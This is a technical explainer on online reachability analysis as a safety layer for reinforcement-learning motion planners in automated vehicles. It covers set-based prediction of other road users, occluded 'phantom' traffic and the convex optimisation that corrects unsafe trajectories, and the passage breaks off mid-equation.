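# Online reachability analysis as a safety layer for reinforcement-learning motion planners

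## What does a run-time safety layer add to a learned planner?

An automated vehicle's motion planner is a program that decides, several times a second, what path and speed the vehicle will follow over the next few seconds. Engineers long wrote these planners by hand, as rules or optimisation problems, but many researchers now train them by reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error. A trained planner can cope with traffic that nobody wrote a rule for, but it can also propose a trajectory that ends in a crash, and ordinary training does not rule this out.

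A safety layer is a separate module between the trained planner and the vehicle that checks each proposed motion before the vehicle acts on it and changes any that fail. Some authors call it a shield or a safety filter. One way to build it is with online reachability analysis. During the drive, a computer works out everywhere that other road users could occupy in the next few seconds, and which motions keep the ego vehicle (the automated vehicle) clear of them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Automated Vehicles via Online Reachability Analysis* (Wang and Althoff, 2023) describes such a layer, built for a planner that outputs a complete two-second trajectory.

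### What the planner learns

Reinforcement learning treats driving as a loop. At each step, the learning program, called the agent, receives a description of the current state, such as the car's speed and the gaps to nearby cars. The agent picks an action, the traffic moves, and the agent receives a number called the reward. The policy is the rule that turns a state into an action or, more often, into a probability for each possible action. In current systems, it is a neural network. Training adjusts the network to maximize the expected sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and the factor γ, slightly below 1, gives later rewards less weight.

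A reinforcement-learning method is model-free if its algorithm neither builds nor uses a model of how traffic evolves. It learns from the outcomes of the actions it has tried, so it needs little expert knowledge, but it is dangerous because the agent learns that an action is bad by taking it. Krasowski (2024), in *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning*, notes that this random exploration inherently contradicts a safety guarantee, and that developers therefore train and test such agents mainly in simulation.

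An action can be discrete, meaning an item from a short list such as "change to the left lane", or continuous, meaning one or more numbers from a range. Wang and Althoff use continuous actions, and each action is a whole sequence of control inputs. Their policy returns one input for motion along the road and one for motion across it at every 0.04-second step of a two-second planning horizon (the length of time that one plan covers), or about a hundred numbers per action. Most reinforcement-learning agents choose only the next input, but a vehicle needs a plan to follow while it computes the next one, and a safety layer needs a trajectory to check.

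### Why a penalty leaves crashes possible

Subtracting reward for collisions can teach a planner caution, but a policy that maximises reward will still risk a crash whenever the expected return is high enough. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Lane Changing Using Set-Based Prediction* (Krasowski, Wang and Althoff, 2020) gave a highway lane-changing agent 100 points for reaching its goal, 5 for each step in the goal's lane and −100 for a collision. A 1% chance of a crash therefore carries an expected penalty of one point, a fifth of the reward for a single step in the goal's lane. The expected loss is larger than this because a crash also ends the episode and forfeits any later reward. Although the reward also punished following too closely, agents that trained and drove without a safety layer still caused collisions in about 1% of the test scenarios.

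A larger penalty shifts the trade-off but does not remove it. According to the 2026 textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the penalty can also fail because of bad scaling or because the network misjudges the value of situations unlike those it met in training. The second problem matters a good deal on the road, where unfamiliar situations cause the most concern.

Constrained reinforcement learning tracks safety as a cost separate from the reward. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected total cost J_c does not exceed a limit d. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes this framework, called the constrained Markov decision process. Because the limit applies to an average, a policy that crashes once in a thousand drives meets the constraint if a crash has a cost of 1 and d is 0.001. *Sampling-Based Safe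 Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a stronger result, that the constraint holds with high probability in every episode of learning, but the constraint still limits expected cost rather than the cost of each trajectory.

These softer methods have the advantage of needing no model of the vehicle or its surroundings, and they may well be the better choice where a failure does little harm. For driving, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) argue in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* for hard guarantees during both training and use. These guarantees require prior knowledge of how the system can behave.

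### What a check on each action can exclude

The safety layer uses reachable sets, each of which contains every state a system can be in at a given time under the permitted inputs and disturbances. For example, a car travelling at 30 m/s that can brake or accelerate at up to 10 m/s² will be 25 to 35 metres further on after one second. That interval is its reachable set of positions.

For realistic vehicle dynamics, the exact set is usually infeasible to compute, so engineers compute an over-approximation, a set that certainly contains the true one and may be larger. In the example, 24 to 36 metres would be a valid over-approximation. An ego vehicle that stays out of this interval also stays out of the true one, but it gives up two metres of road that were free. An interval of 26 to 34 metres would not work, because it leaves out the position the car reaches if it brakes hardest.

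Krasowski and colleagues express the check as a function φ(s, a), which equals 1 if the check verifies action a as safe in state s and 0 otherwise. An action is verified only if every state it might lead to is safe and has at least one further verified action. It follows by induction that a vehicle that starts in a state with a verified action, and takes only verified actions, never reaches a state without one. The check rejects all dangerous actions, but it also rejects some harmless ones because the reachable sets it uses are too large.

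The safety layer's guarantees hold only relative to a model. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) give the example of a vision system in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. A shield can keep the agent out of every state that the model marks as a collision, but it cannot ensure that the camera software has classified an object correctly. The layer therefore relies on explicit assumptions about physics, sensors and other people's driving, rather than on statistical evidence that the policy is safe. Engineers can examine those assumptions without inspecting the neural network.

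### Masking, replacement and projection

Once a check exists, there are three established ways to use it.

With action masking, the safety layer removes unsafe actions before the policy chooses. If a policy gives three manoeuvres the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the first is unsafe, masking sets its probability to zero and rescales the others to 0.6 and 0.4.

In action replacement, if the planner proposes an action that fails the safety check, the layer substitutes one that passes. It either picks a safe action at random or uses the output of a fail-safe controller, such as a braking manoeuvre. The substitute may differ greatly from the proposed action. With a fail-safe controller, however, the layer does not have to compute the whole set of safe actions, and Krasowski and colleagues consider this the only feasible form of replacement when time is short and the scene is complex.

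Action projection also acts after the policy proposes an action, but it selects the safe action closest to that proposal, so it changes the policy's choice only as much as safety requires. Formally, it minimises a distance between the proposed action a and a candidate â, subject to φ(s, â) = 1. This requires a measure of distance between actions, which is hard to define for choices such as "change left" and "keep lane".

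The type of action largely determines which of these is practical. With four possible manoeuvres, the layer can check each one and know the complete set of safe actions. A continuous range contains infinitely many actions, so checking a sample leaves the points in between untested. Even a coarse grid is infeasible for the two-second sequences described above, because ten values for each of a hundred numbers would give 10¹⁰⁰ candidates. The layer has to describe the safe actions as a region, using inequalities that an optimiser can handle. Masking is harder still, since the policy must be able to draw actions directly from that region. Krasowski and colleagues proposed what they describe as the first masking formulation for continuous actions, which shrinks the full range of actions onto the safe one. However, it requires both to be boxes with the same centre, and safe regions in traffic rarely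 have that shape.

### From verified plans to verified learners

The check predates its use with learned planners. Althoff and Dolan (2014), in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, developed it for conventional planners and tested it on a Cadillac SRX at Carnegie Mellon University. They verified safety during the drive because every traffic situation is unique, so no database could hold the answers in advance. Simulation could not guarantee safety either, because a scene has infinitely many possible futures and a computer can simulate only finitely many.

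In Althoff and Dolan's scheme, the vehicle always holds a verified plan. Each new plan branches off the old one at the point the vehicle will have reached when verification finishes. The vehicle switches to the new plan if it passes and otherwise stays on the old one, which ends with braking to a stop in a safe place. This guarantees legal safety, meaning that the ego vehicle causes no collision as long as others keep to the assumed traffic rules. Althoff and Dolan also remarked that any kind of trajectory planner could supply the plans, which left room for a learned one. The case for online checking is, if anything, stronger for a learned planner because, as Krasowski observes, verifying a policy in advance would require covering every traffic situation that could occur, and starting again after each update of the policy.

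Shielding came to reinforcement learning from formal methods. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017; presented at AAAI in February 2018) starts from a safety rule and a coarse model of the environment with finitely many states. The rule is written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "this never happens". The method treats the rule and the model as a game against the environment and computes, before training starts, which actions keep the agent able to win. In the paper's example, the shield has to slow a car heading for a cliff long before it reaches the edge, when nothing abnormal has happened yet. The paper also requires the shield to interfere only when an action could endanger safety. The approach suits small discrete worlds, not a motorway with freely moving cars, because the computation needed to build the shield grows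 exponentially with the number of states.

*High-level decision making for safe and reasonable autonomous lane changing* (Mirchevska, Pek and colleagues, 2018) combines formal verification with a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the long-run reward of each available action. The agent used 13 continuous features to decide when to change lanes on simulated highways. It could choose only verified actions, and it learned the task without causing collisions.

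The 2020 system of Krasowski, Wang and Althoff extended that work to recorded German highway traffic. Its agent can change lanes to the left, change lanes to the right or stay in its lane, with a provably safe adaptive cruise control as a fallback. To build the mask, the layer first removes any action that would take the car off the road. For each remaining action, a conventional planner samples trajectories with different durations, final speeds and lateral offsets, discards those the car could not physically drive, and selects the best of the rest. The layer then appends a full-braking segment, which the car never drives, to test whether the car could still stop safely at the end of the planned trajectory.

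The safety layer then compares each action with other traffic. A prediction tool called SPOT supplies the area that each surrounding vehicle could occupy in every time interval, given physical limits and traffic rules. The action receives a 1 in the mask if the ego vehicle's own area does not overlap any of these areas in any interval and the end of the trajectory passes the braking test. Otherwise it receives a 0, which sets its score to minus infinity so that the policy cannot select it. If every entry is 0, the cruise controller takes over and keeps a safe distance within the lane for as long as necessary.

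A list of manoeuvres makes the check simple, but it limits the driving. The agent decides whether to change lanes, and another planner shapes the manoeuvre. Wang and Althoff point out that such a coarse choice can keep the agent's performance below the optimum, so they moved to continuous actions and replaced the mask with projection. To their knowledge, no earlier work had given a learned planner with continuous actions a hard guarantee without a time limit.

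### One planning cycle

In their design, each cycle runs through five steps.

1. The policy proposes. It reads the state of the ego vehicle, the surrounding traffic, the lane and the goal, and returns a two-second sequence of inputs, which defines the intended trajectory.

2. The layer predicts. For each time interval up to two seconds ahead, it computes the whole area that other road users could occupy if they respect physical limits and traffic rules. Road boundaries count as fixed obstacles.

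3. The layer finds the free space. It computes where the ego vehicle could go, one step at a time, and removes every position that would overlap the predicted areas. Connected over time, the remaining areas form driving corridors. A corridor is usable only if it leads to an invariably safe set, a set of states from which the vehicle can avoid collision for all future time under the same assumptions about others.

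4. The layer corrects. An optimiser searches for the input sequence closest to the proposal that stays inside a usable corridor and ends in the safe set, first for motion along the road and then for motion across it.

5. The vehicle executes the result for 0.4 seconds, after which the next cycle begins. If the optimiser finds no solution, the vehicle continues on the last verified trajectory, and if that runs out before a new one is ready, an emergency planner takes control.

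## How does the layer predict where other road users could be?

Every later step of the planning cycle depends on the prediction, and none would detect the error if it left out a place that another car can reach. Wang and Althoff use set-based prediction, which returns an area called an occupancy for each road user and time interval. *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules* (Koschi and Althoff, 2020) describes the method in detail.

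Suppose a car is driving at 20 m/s in the ego vehicle's lane on a motorway, with its rear bumper 30 metres ahead of the ego vehicle's front bumper. To verify a two-second plan, the layer must predict where that car could be at every moment of those two seconds.

### Likely, possible and lawful behaviour

The simplest prediction is a single path. At constant speed, the car covers 40 metres in two seconds, which puts its rear bumper 70 metres ahead of the point where the ego vehicle's front bumper started. A neural network trained on recorded traffic may predict a better path, or several paths with a weight for each, but the driver can still do something else. If the driver brakes at 8 m/s², the car covers only 24 metres, leaving 54 metres of free road for a plan that assumed 70. According to *SPOT*, CommonRoad's web page for the prediction tool, a constant-speed forecast may be enough for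 choosing a driving strategy, but safe motion plans require the set of all possible behaviours, including full braking, full acceleration and arbitrary lane changes.

A probability distribution can cover many possible futures, but Althoff and Magdici (2016), in *Set-Based Prediction of Traffic Participants on Arbitrary Road Networks*, object that it yields only a probability of collision and cannot prove that a manoeuvre is collision-free. A bell curve, for example, gives every position on the road some probability. To move at all, the planner has to ignore positions below some probability threshold, and the other car may still end up in one of them. The remaining risk would have to be tiny to match human drivers. Koschi (2021), in *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants and its Applications to Safe Motion Planning*, uses US figures for 2015 to calculate a rate equivalent to about one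 accident with casualties per 1.8 million kilometres.

Another option is to assume that the car ahead brakes as hard as it can and stays in its lane. Wang's earlier safety layer relied on this assumption, and Wang and Althoff compared the assumption with set-based prediction in a highway example. Both predictions were adequate 0.4 seconds ahead. One second ahead, the braking assumption failed to account for another vehicle's lane change, while the set-based prediction contained the vehicle's actual position. Braking as hard as possible covers the worst case along the road, because it leaves the car further back at every later moment than any other manoeuvre would. Sideways motion has no equivalent worst case, because no single way of steering takes the car furthest to the side at every moment.

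Set-based prediction covers everything a road user can physically do without breaking traffic rules, which Koschi calls acceptable behaviour. Koschi points out that if it covered everything physically possible, the ego vehicle could never pass an oncoming car on a two-lane road, because that car might swerve at any time. The traffic rules come from the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, and engineers can loosen them. By default, the prediction allows for speeds up to 20% above the limit.

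A prediction that assumes road users obey traffic rules can be wrong when they break them. Koschi and Althoff reply that a guarantee under this assumption is better than none, and they say most probabilistic methods offer none. The strength of their argument depends on how often drivers break the rules and how the layer adjusts its limits when they do.

Predicting likely paths still helps a vehicle drive well. *SanDRA* (2025), in which a large language model chooses the manoeuvres, uses the most likely trajectories to capture how vehicles respond to one another and set-based predictions to ensure safety. In Wang and Althoff's design, the trained policy receives only the current distances and relative speeds of other vehicles, so it has to learn what their drivers are likely to do.

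### What a car can do in two seconds

Koschi and Althoff replace the exact reachable set with the reachable sets of several simpler motion models, called abstractions. Each abstraction enforces a few limits and ignores the rest, so its reachable set contains that of the real vehicle.

The most basic abstraction treats the car as a point that can accelerate in any direction at up to a_max. Tyre grip sets this limit, because braking, accelerating and cornering all use the same grip. A point that starts at position p₀ with velocity v₀ and never accelerates is at p₀ + v₀t after t seconds. Accelerating at a_max in a constant direction moves it ½a_max·t² away from there, and no other acceleration within the limit can move it further. The reachable positions therefore fill a disc of radius ½a_max·t² centred on p₀ + v₀t.

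With Koschi and Althoff's default maximum acceleration of 8 m/s², the radius is 0.64 metres after 0.4 seconds, 4 metres after one second and 16 metres after two. Motorway lanes are usually less than 4 metres wide, so a lane change is impossible within 0.4 seconds but possible within one second. This fits the failure of the braking assumption in Wang and Althoff's example. After two seconds, the car ahead, which started at 20 m/s, has moved between 24 and 56 metres (40 ± 16), and its speed is between 4 and 36 m/s.

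A separate abstraction limits speed. It matters for pedestrians, but the default for cars is 70 m/s, which a car at 20 m/s would take more than six seconds to reach even if it accelerated at 8 m/s². The limit therefore has no effect on a two-second plan, and Koschi and Althoff leave this model out when they predict vehicles.

The disc extends too far at the front and at the sides, where it reaches 16 metres to the left and right of the car. A lane-following abstraction reduces it by assuming, by default, that the car can use any lane that runs in its own direction, including by changing lanes, but does not enter oncoming lanes or reverse. It also assumes that the car stays within the speed limit, with the 20% margin, and within the limits of its engine power.

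Power is force times speed, so at full power the driving force falls as the car gets faster. The model includes this limit through a switching speed v_S, above which the forward acceleration cannot exceed a_max·v_S/v. The default v_S is 7 m/s, so the car in the example can at first accelerate at no more than 8 × 7/20 = 2.8 m/s². Solving dv/dt = 56/v gives v² = 20² + 112t, so after two seconds the car has reached at most 25 m/s and travelled at most about 45 metres, instead of 56.

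The car ahead therefore moves between 24 and about 45 metres. Its rear bumper is then at least 54 metres ahead of the ego vehicle's starting point, and its speed may be as low as 4 m/s. The ego vehicle needs only the lower end of the range to follow the car, but the upper end would matter if it were to pull in ahead.

On a curved road, the lane-following model measures progress along the shortest path through the permitted lanes, which follows the inside of every bend. No real car can make faster progress than one on this path, so the model never underestimates how far a car could get. The same path cannot show how far back a braking car could be, because a car on a longer line makes less progress. The model therefore puts no limit on braking, and the disc sets the rear edge of the prediction.

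These figures assume perfect measurements. In practice, the calculation starts from a set of possible positions, speeds and headings, and an error of 0.5 m/s in the measured speed extends the range of predicted positions by a metre at each end after two seconds. The software also allows for the car's length and width in every direction the car might be facing.

The choice of limits matters more than either of these details. Wang and Althoff set the maximum acceleration to 11.5 m/s² and the switching speed to 5 m/s. With those settings, the car ahead could stop after about 17 metres, so the road certain to be free shrinks from 54 metres to 47. The forward limit stays near 45 metres because the product of the two settings hardly changes.

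Two further abstractions are mainly useful in towns. One concerns the turning radius. Because a car cannot slide sideways, its inner rear wheel cannot enter a certain circle on each side of the car, however hard the driver steers. The prediction leaves these circles out, on the assumption that nobody makes a full turn within a lane. Koschi and Althoff's default values are very cautious, giving circles with a radius of only about a quarter of a metre for a car 1.8 metres wide.

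The other abstraction applies priority rules, closing parts of a junction to drivers who have to give way or who face a red light. The layer needs a map and current information about the traffic lights to do this. In March 2019, Koschi and Althoff ran the prediction in a BMW on four drives between Unterschleißheim and Munich. The car had no priority data, so in a few situations the prediction allowed an oncoming vehicle to cross the ego vehicle's lane, and the planner could not find a new safe trajectory.

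Wang and Althoff tested their layer on motorway recordings and used neither of these models. Omitting a rule can only make the predicted area larger, so it does not weaken the guarantee.

### Intersecting and subtracting areas

Suppose that two abstractions give the sets R₁ and R₂, each of which contains the true reachable set R. Their intersection also contains R, and it is usually much smaller than either set alone. In the highway scene, the disc allows 24 to 56 metres and the lane-following model allows nothing beyond 45, which leaves 24 to 45. The same reasoning holds for any number of abstractions, so engineers can add a new rule as a separate model without changing the others, as long as they show that the new model contains all lawful behaviour.

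The intersection can still be larger than necessary. Reaching the same spot may require a different manoeuvre under each model, and perhaps no single manoeuvre satisfies all of them. Koschi and Althoff's software enlarges the prediction further by storing positions and speeds separately to save time. It would combine every distance from 24 to 45 metres with every speed from 4 to 25 m/s, although a car that has covered 45 metres cannot be travelling at 4 m/s. This does not force a following vehicle to be more cautious, because full braking by the car ahead produces both the shortest distance and the lowest speed.

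The last abstraction works by subtraction. Traffic law requires a driver behind the ego vehicle to keep a safe distance, and it requires a driver who merges in front to leave enough room. The prediction can therefore treat a stretch of lane around the ego vehicle as closed to those drivers. In its simplest form, the distance owed by a merging car is

d = v_ego·T + v_ego²/(2a_ego) − v²/(2a),

where T is the ego vehicle's reaction time, v and a are the other car's speed and braking limit, and v_ego and a_ego are those of the ego vehicle. The first two terms add up to the ego vehicle's stopping distance, and the third is the other car's. If both cars drive at 25 m/s and can brake equally hard, the difference is the 25 metres that the ego vehicle covers in a reaction time of one second.

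For subtraction, the layer must instead use an under-approximation Ŝ of the safe-distance area, a set that is certain to lie inside the true area S. Removing Ŝ from the prediction then leaves at least as much as removing S would. If the true distance is 25 metres and the layer subtracts 23, the prediction keeps two metres of road that the other driver may not lawfully enter, which is harmless. If the layer subtracts 28, a driver could lawfully pull into the last three metres while the layer treats them as empty.

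Koschi and Althoff achieve this by using the highest speed the other car could have reached and the lowest for the ego vehicle, which makes the distance shortest. They also find the earliest moment the other driver could lawfully merge. From then on, that driver might be in front of the ego vehicle and might brake hard, so the closed stretch can grow only by the other car's braking distance. The turning circles must also be under-approximations, because the prediction subtracts them too.

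The rule does not apply to the car ahead in the highway scene, because that car is already in front and the ego vehicle is responsible for keeping a safe distance. Without the rule, however, any car in the next lane could cut in directly in front of the ego vehicle, and any car behind could run into it, so few plans would pass on a busy motorway.

Other traffic can also shrink the sets. In *Interaction-Aware Occupancy Prediction of Road Vehicles* (2017), Koschi and Althoff assume that a car that cannot overtake can get no further than the furthest point the car ahead could reach. Koschi reports that this frees a lot of road where overtaking is impossible but would bring little benefit on a multi-lane road.

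Some newer methods estimate a driver's limits from recent behaviour. But in *Behavior-Aware Online Prediction of Obstacle Occupancy using Zonotopes* (2025), the predicted sets of positions contained the vehicle's actual position ten steps ahead in only 77% of cases.

### Checking the time in between

Predicting a set of possible positions only at separate instants could still miss a collision between them. For example, suppose two cars, each 4.5 metres long, approach each other in the same lane at 25 m/s. They close at 50 m/s, so if a simulation let them pass through each other, they would overlap for 9/50 = 0.18 seconds. Checks every 0.25 seconds could fall before and after the overlap and miss the collision.

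The layer therefore computes the set of all positions that a car could occupy at any moment within an interval. For the disc model, it takes the path that the car would cover during the interval at constant velocity and places the disc for the end of the interval around every point on it. In the last 0.04-second step of the highway scene, the car would move from 39.2 to 40 metres at constant velocity. The disc at the end has a radius of 16 metres, so the set begins at 23.2 metres, which is slightly more cautious than the 24 metres for the instant at two seconds. Longer intervals increase this extra margin but require fewer sets.

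### Pedestrians and cyclists

Koschi and Althoff give each kind of road user its own limits and its own map layer. These are their defaults:

| Road user | Maximum acceleration | Maximum speed | Where they may go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicle | 8.0 m/s² | 70 m/s, or 1.2 times the speed limit if that is lower | Lanes in the direction of travel |
| Cyclist | 3.5 m/s² | 12 m/s | Bicycle lanes and, if the engineers choose, the rest of the carriageway |
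| Pedestrian | 1.0 m/s² | 2.0 m/s | Pavements, crossings and, if the engineers choose, other areas |

The prediction treats a cyclist as a slow vehicle without an engine limit. A cyclist riding at 5 m/s could stop within about 3.6 metres or travel 17 metres in two seconds. This works only if the map shows a lane the cyclist could be using. On the 2019 drives, the map showed no such lane for a cyclist riding beside the ego vehicle, so the layer used the acceleration disc alone, which in theory allowed the cyclist to turn straight into the ego vehicle's path.

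Pedestrians can turn on the spot and have no lane to follow, so only the acceleration disc, the speed limit and the rules about where they may walk apply to them. If only acceleration were limited, someone walking at 1.4 m/s could be 4.8 metres ahead after two seconds. The 2 m/s speed limit reduces this to about 3.8 metres, because the person reaches that speed after 0.6 seconds.

It is harder to predict whether a pedestrian will step into the road. A car could hardly drive past a busy pavement if every pedestrian were treated as likely to do so, but the prediction would miss jaywalkers if none were. A 2018 paper by Koschi, Pek, Beikirch and Althoff, included in Koschi's dissertation, therefore expands the predicted area in stages. The prediction first confines pedestrians to pavements and to crossings where they have priority. The layer then tests whether the person could stay within this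 area, given their speed and maximum deceleration. If not, it adds the space that the person needs to stop in the road. At 1.4 m/s and a deceleration of 0.6 m/s², this is a circle with a radius of about 1.6 metres. If the person's motion no longer fits that either, the layer adds a corridor two metres wide straight across the road. The prediction also allows someone who is already on the road to walk along a one-metre strip at its edge.

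In one recorded case, a pedestrian stepped off the kerb at 1.40 m/s, and the prediction covered only stopping near the edge. Half a second later, after another step, the pedestrian was moving at 1.58 m/s and the prediction switched to a full crossing. This delay gives an approaching car half a second less to respond. In a simulation of a similar case, a car travelling at 13.8 m/s could avoid the predicted area only by swerving into the next lane, but at 12.5 m/s it could also brake in time.

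The 2018 paper compared the acceleration and speed limits with the recorded paths of 400 people, 11 of them filmed from a moving vehicle and 389 in a street in Zurich. The predicted areas contained every path. This is good evidence that the limits hold for people who are walking, but the recordings included no runners, and the comparison did not test the rules about crossing the road.

Koschi and Althoff also tried the method on a real car in November 2018. A BMW drove through a car park at 2 m/s along trajectories planned without considering pedestrians. The layer added a braking manoeuvre to each trajectory and checked it against the area predicted for a pedestrian who was blocking the way. When no new trajectory passed the check, the car followed the last verified one and stopped in front of the pedestrian. It set off again once the pedestrian had walked away.

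### Road users out of sight

The prediction described so far covers only road users the sensors have detected. The vehicle also has to allow for hidden ones, such as a cyclist behind a lorry or a car around the corner. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) lists three collisions in 2023 and 2024 between driverless Waymo cars and road users hidden by a bus, a delivery truck and an SUV. All three caused only minor injuries, and the official reports assign no blame.

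Koschi and Althoff account for road users the sensors may have missed by adding phantom ones. They define the field of view as the area in which the sensors are certain to detect everyone, so an undetected road user can only enter it by crossing its edge. The layer finds every place where a lane, cycle path or pavement crosses the edge, and puts a phantom there if someone coming from that place could affect the ego vehicle. It then predicts the phantom's movement as it would any other road user's.

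A phantom must represent every road user that might be hidden behind it, so its starting position covers the whole stretch of the edge across the lane, and its starting speed ranges from zero to the permitted maximum. A phantom vehicle faces along its lane, while a phantom pedestrian can face in any direction. A hidden car further away needs no separate phantom, because it would arrive later than one at the edge. In the ego vehicle's own lane, the phantom ahead is a stationary obstacle, so the ego vehicle must always be able to stop within the distance it can see.

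In a simulated junction in Munich, with a sensor range of 33 metres and several vehicles blocking the view, the method created three phantom vehicles, two phantom cyclists and 24 stationary obstacles. On the 2019 drives, it predicted 211,863 phantoms and 163,715 detected road users, which shows that the software can handle large numbers of phantoms in real traffic. However, the field of view on those drives was a fixed rectangle of 100 by 60 metres that ignored objects blocking the view, so the drives did not test cases such as a child hidden behind a parked car.

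Phantoms also make the vehicle more cautious. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) warn in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* that driving becomes unnaturally defensive unless the vehicle makes some assumptions about hidden road users, such as that their speed is reasonable. Koschi and Althoff's speed limits and priority rules provide such assumptions. In the Munich simulation, the ego vehicle had right of way over a hidden oncoming car, so the prediction excluded left turns by that phantom across the ego vehicle's path.

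More recent methods also use what the vehicle has already seen. Suppose a parked lorry hides 20 metres of a lane, and both ends of the hidden stretch have been in view for two seconds without any car entering or leaving. Any car still hidden there must have averaged less than 10 m/s, whereas a phantom based only on the current view could be moving at the full permitted speed. Nyberg and colleagues track such hidden states over time. *Worst-Case Hidden-Vehicle Trajectory Search in Spatiotemporal Occlusion Regions* (2026) keeps a hidden state only if some past motion could have led to it without contradicting earlier observations. This adds to a computation that, according to *Occlusion-Aware Contingency Safety-Critical Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), is already heavy at dense urban junctions.

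A planner that ignores possible hidden traffic can still drive badly even with a correct safety filter. Nyberg and colleagues simulated a car approaching the crest of a hill at about 15 m/s while its view shrinks from 50 metres to 15. Braking at 5 m/s², the car needs 22.5 metres to stop, even without any delay. A planner that ignored hidden traffic could not stop in time for a stationary car behind the crest. When they added a safety filter to the same planner, the car drove on unchanged for two seconds and then braked hard, whether or not anything was there. If the road turned out to be empty, it accelerated sharply until the filter intervened again. A third version took the possible hidden car into account while planning, so it slowed down early and never needed the filter.

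## How does the layer correct an unsafe continuous action?

The prediction gives the layer the area that other road users could occupy at each moment of the next two seconds. The layer then has to turn the policy's proposal into a trajectory that stays out of that area and differs from the proposal as little as possible.

Suppose the ego vehicle in the highway scene also drives at 20 m/s and has no room in the next lane. The car ahead may brake at up to 8 m/s², so after two seconds the road is certain to be free only up to 54 metres. For simplicity, assume the policy proposes one constant acceleration u. The ego vehicle's front bumper then covers 20 × 2 + ½u × 2² = 40 + 2u metres in two seconds. To avoid contact, 40 + 2u must be at most 54, so u can be at most 7 m/s². Earlier moments set looser limits because the other car has had less time to brake. The layer chooses the permitted value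 nearest to the proposal, so it lowers a proposal of 8 m/s² to 7 m/s² and leaves a proposal of 2 m/s² unchanged.

Few cars could accelerate at 8 m/s² at this speed, but an untrained policy can output almost any acceleration, and Wang and Althoff allow up to 11.5 m/s². If the car ahead has the same limit, the highest permitted acceleration in the example falls to about 3.7 m/s².

Avoiding contact for two seconds is a weak requirement. If the ego vehicle accelerated at 7 m/s², it would end the two seconds at 34 m/s, directly behind a car that might be travelling at 4 m/s. The layer therefore also constrains the final state, and in this scene that constraint is much stricter than the 7 m/s² limit.

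### The optimisation problem

The real proposal consists of 50 inputs for each direction of motion. Write uₖ for the input that the vehicle will execute at step k, ûₖ for the proposed one and xₖ for the vehicle's state. The layer minimises

(u₀ − û₀)² + (u₁ − û₁)² + … + (u₄₉ − û₄₉)²

subject to these conditions:

- xₖ₊₁ = Aₖxₖ + bₖuₖ at every step, where the matrix Aₖ and the vector bₖ describe how the vehicle moves;
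- every input and every state stays within the vehicle's physical limits;
- every state lies in the space that is free at that step;
- the last state, x₅₀, lies in an invariably safe set.

The layer solves this problem once for motion along the road and once for motion across it. Each problem is a convex quadratic program because the quantity being minimized is a sum of squares and the conditions are all linear. The permitted solutions form a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two of them stays inside the set. Because the quantity being minimized is also bowl-shaped, there is a single lowest point, and a solver cannot get stuck at a point that is lower only than its surroundings.

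Driving is not naturally a convex problem. A car can pass a stopped lorry on the left or on the right, but the average of those two trajectories runs into the lorry. The equations of motion also make the problem non-convex, because the effect of steering depends on speed. Most of the layer's work is dividing the problem into convex pieces.

To correct an unsafe action, Wang and Althoff build on two earlier motion planners. They take the driving corridors from *Using Reachable Sets for Trajectory Planning of Automated Vehicles*, by Manzinger, Pek and Althoff, and the vehicle models from *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, by Pek and Althoff. Those planners choose a comfortable trajectory by penalising things like hard acceleration and distance from the lane centre. Wang and Althoff keep the constraints but penalise distance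 from the policy's proposal instead.

### Vehicle models that stay linear

The layer describes positions relative to a reference path, usually the centre line of a lane. The coordinate s is the distance along the path, and d is the sideways distance from it. In these curvilinear coordinates, a bending road becomes a straight strip, and a rule such as "do not reverse" becomes a bound on speed.

The conversion is only approximate. If the car's heading differs from the path's by an angle e, and the path has curvature κ_Γ (one divided by the radius of the bend), then s grows at the rate

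v cos(e) / (1 − dκ_Γ),

where v is the car's speed. The models replace this with v. On a motorway bend with a radius of 1,000 metres, a car 3.5 metres to the inside of the path makes progress only about 0.4% faster than the approximation implies. On a street corner with a radius of 10 metres, the same offset gives an error of more than 50%. The approximation therefore suits the motorway recordings on which Wang and Althoff tested the layer, but a tight turn needs a reference path close to the line that the car will drive.

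For motion along the road, the state consists of position, speed, acceleration and jerk, and the input is jounce. Each of these quantities is the rate of change of the one before it, so the model is linear without further approximation. Wang and Althoff limit jerk to 10 m/s³ in either direction, which makes driving smoother. At that limit, a car at steady speed would need 0.8 seconds to reach an acceleration of 8 m/s². The example ignores this delay because it assumes constant acceleration.

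For motion across the road, they use a kinematic single-track model, which merges the two wheels on each axle into one. The state consists of the offset d, the heading difference e, the curvature κ of the car's own path and the rate at which κ changes. The input is the second derivative of κ. On a straight road the model's central equations are

rate of change of d = v·e, rate of change of e = v·κ.

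At 20 m/s, a heading difference of 0.05 radians, or about 3 degrees, moves the car sideways at 1 m/s. If the optimiser had to choose both the speed v and the heading difference e, their product would make the problem nonlinear. The main reason for planning the motion along the road first is that it fixes v at every step, which makes the equations linear in the remaining variables.

The equation for d also replaces sin(e) with e, which is accurate only for small angles. Wang and Althoff limit the heading difference to 0.1408 radians, about 8 degrees, to keep the relative error of the small-angle formulas below 1%. At 20 m/s, this caps sideways speed at about 2.8 m/s, so the layer cannot plan a faster swerve even if the tyres have enough grip for one.

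Tyre grip sets another limit. Cornering at speed v on a path of curvature κ requires a sideways acceleration of v²κ, and braking uses the same grip. Pek and Althoff therefore require

|κ| ≤ √(a_max² − a²) / v²,

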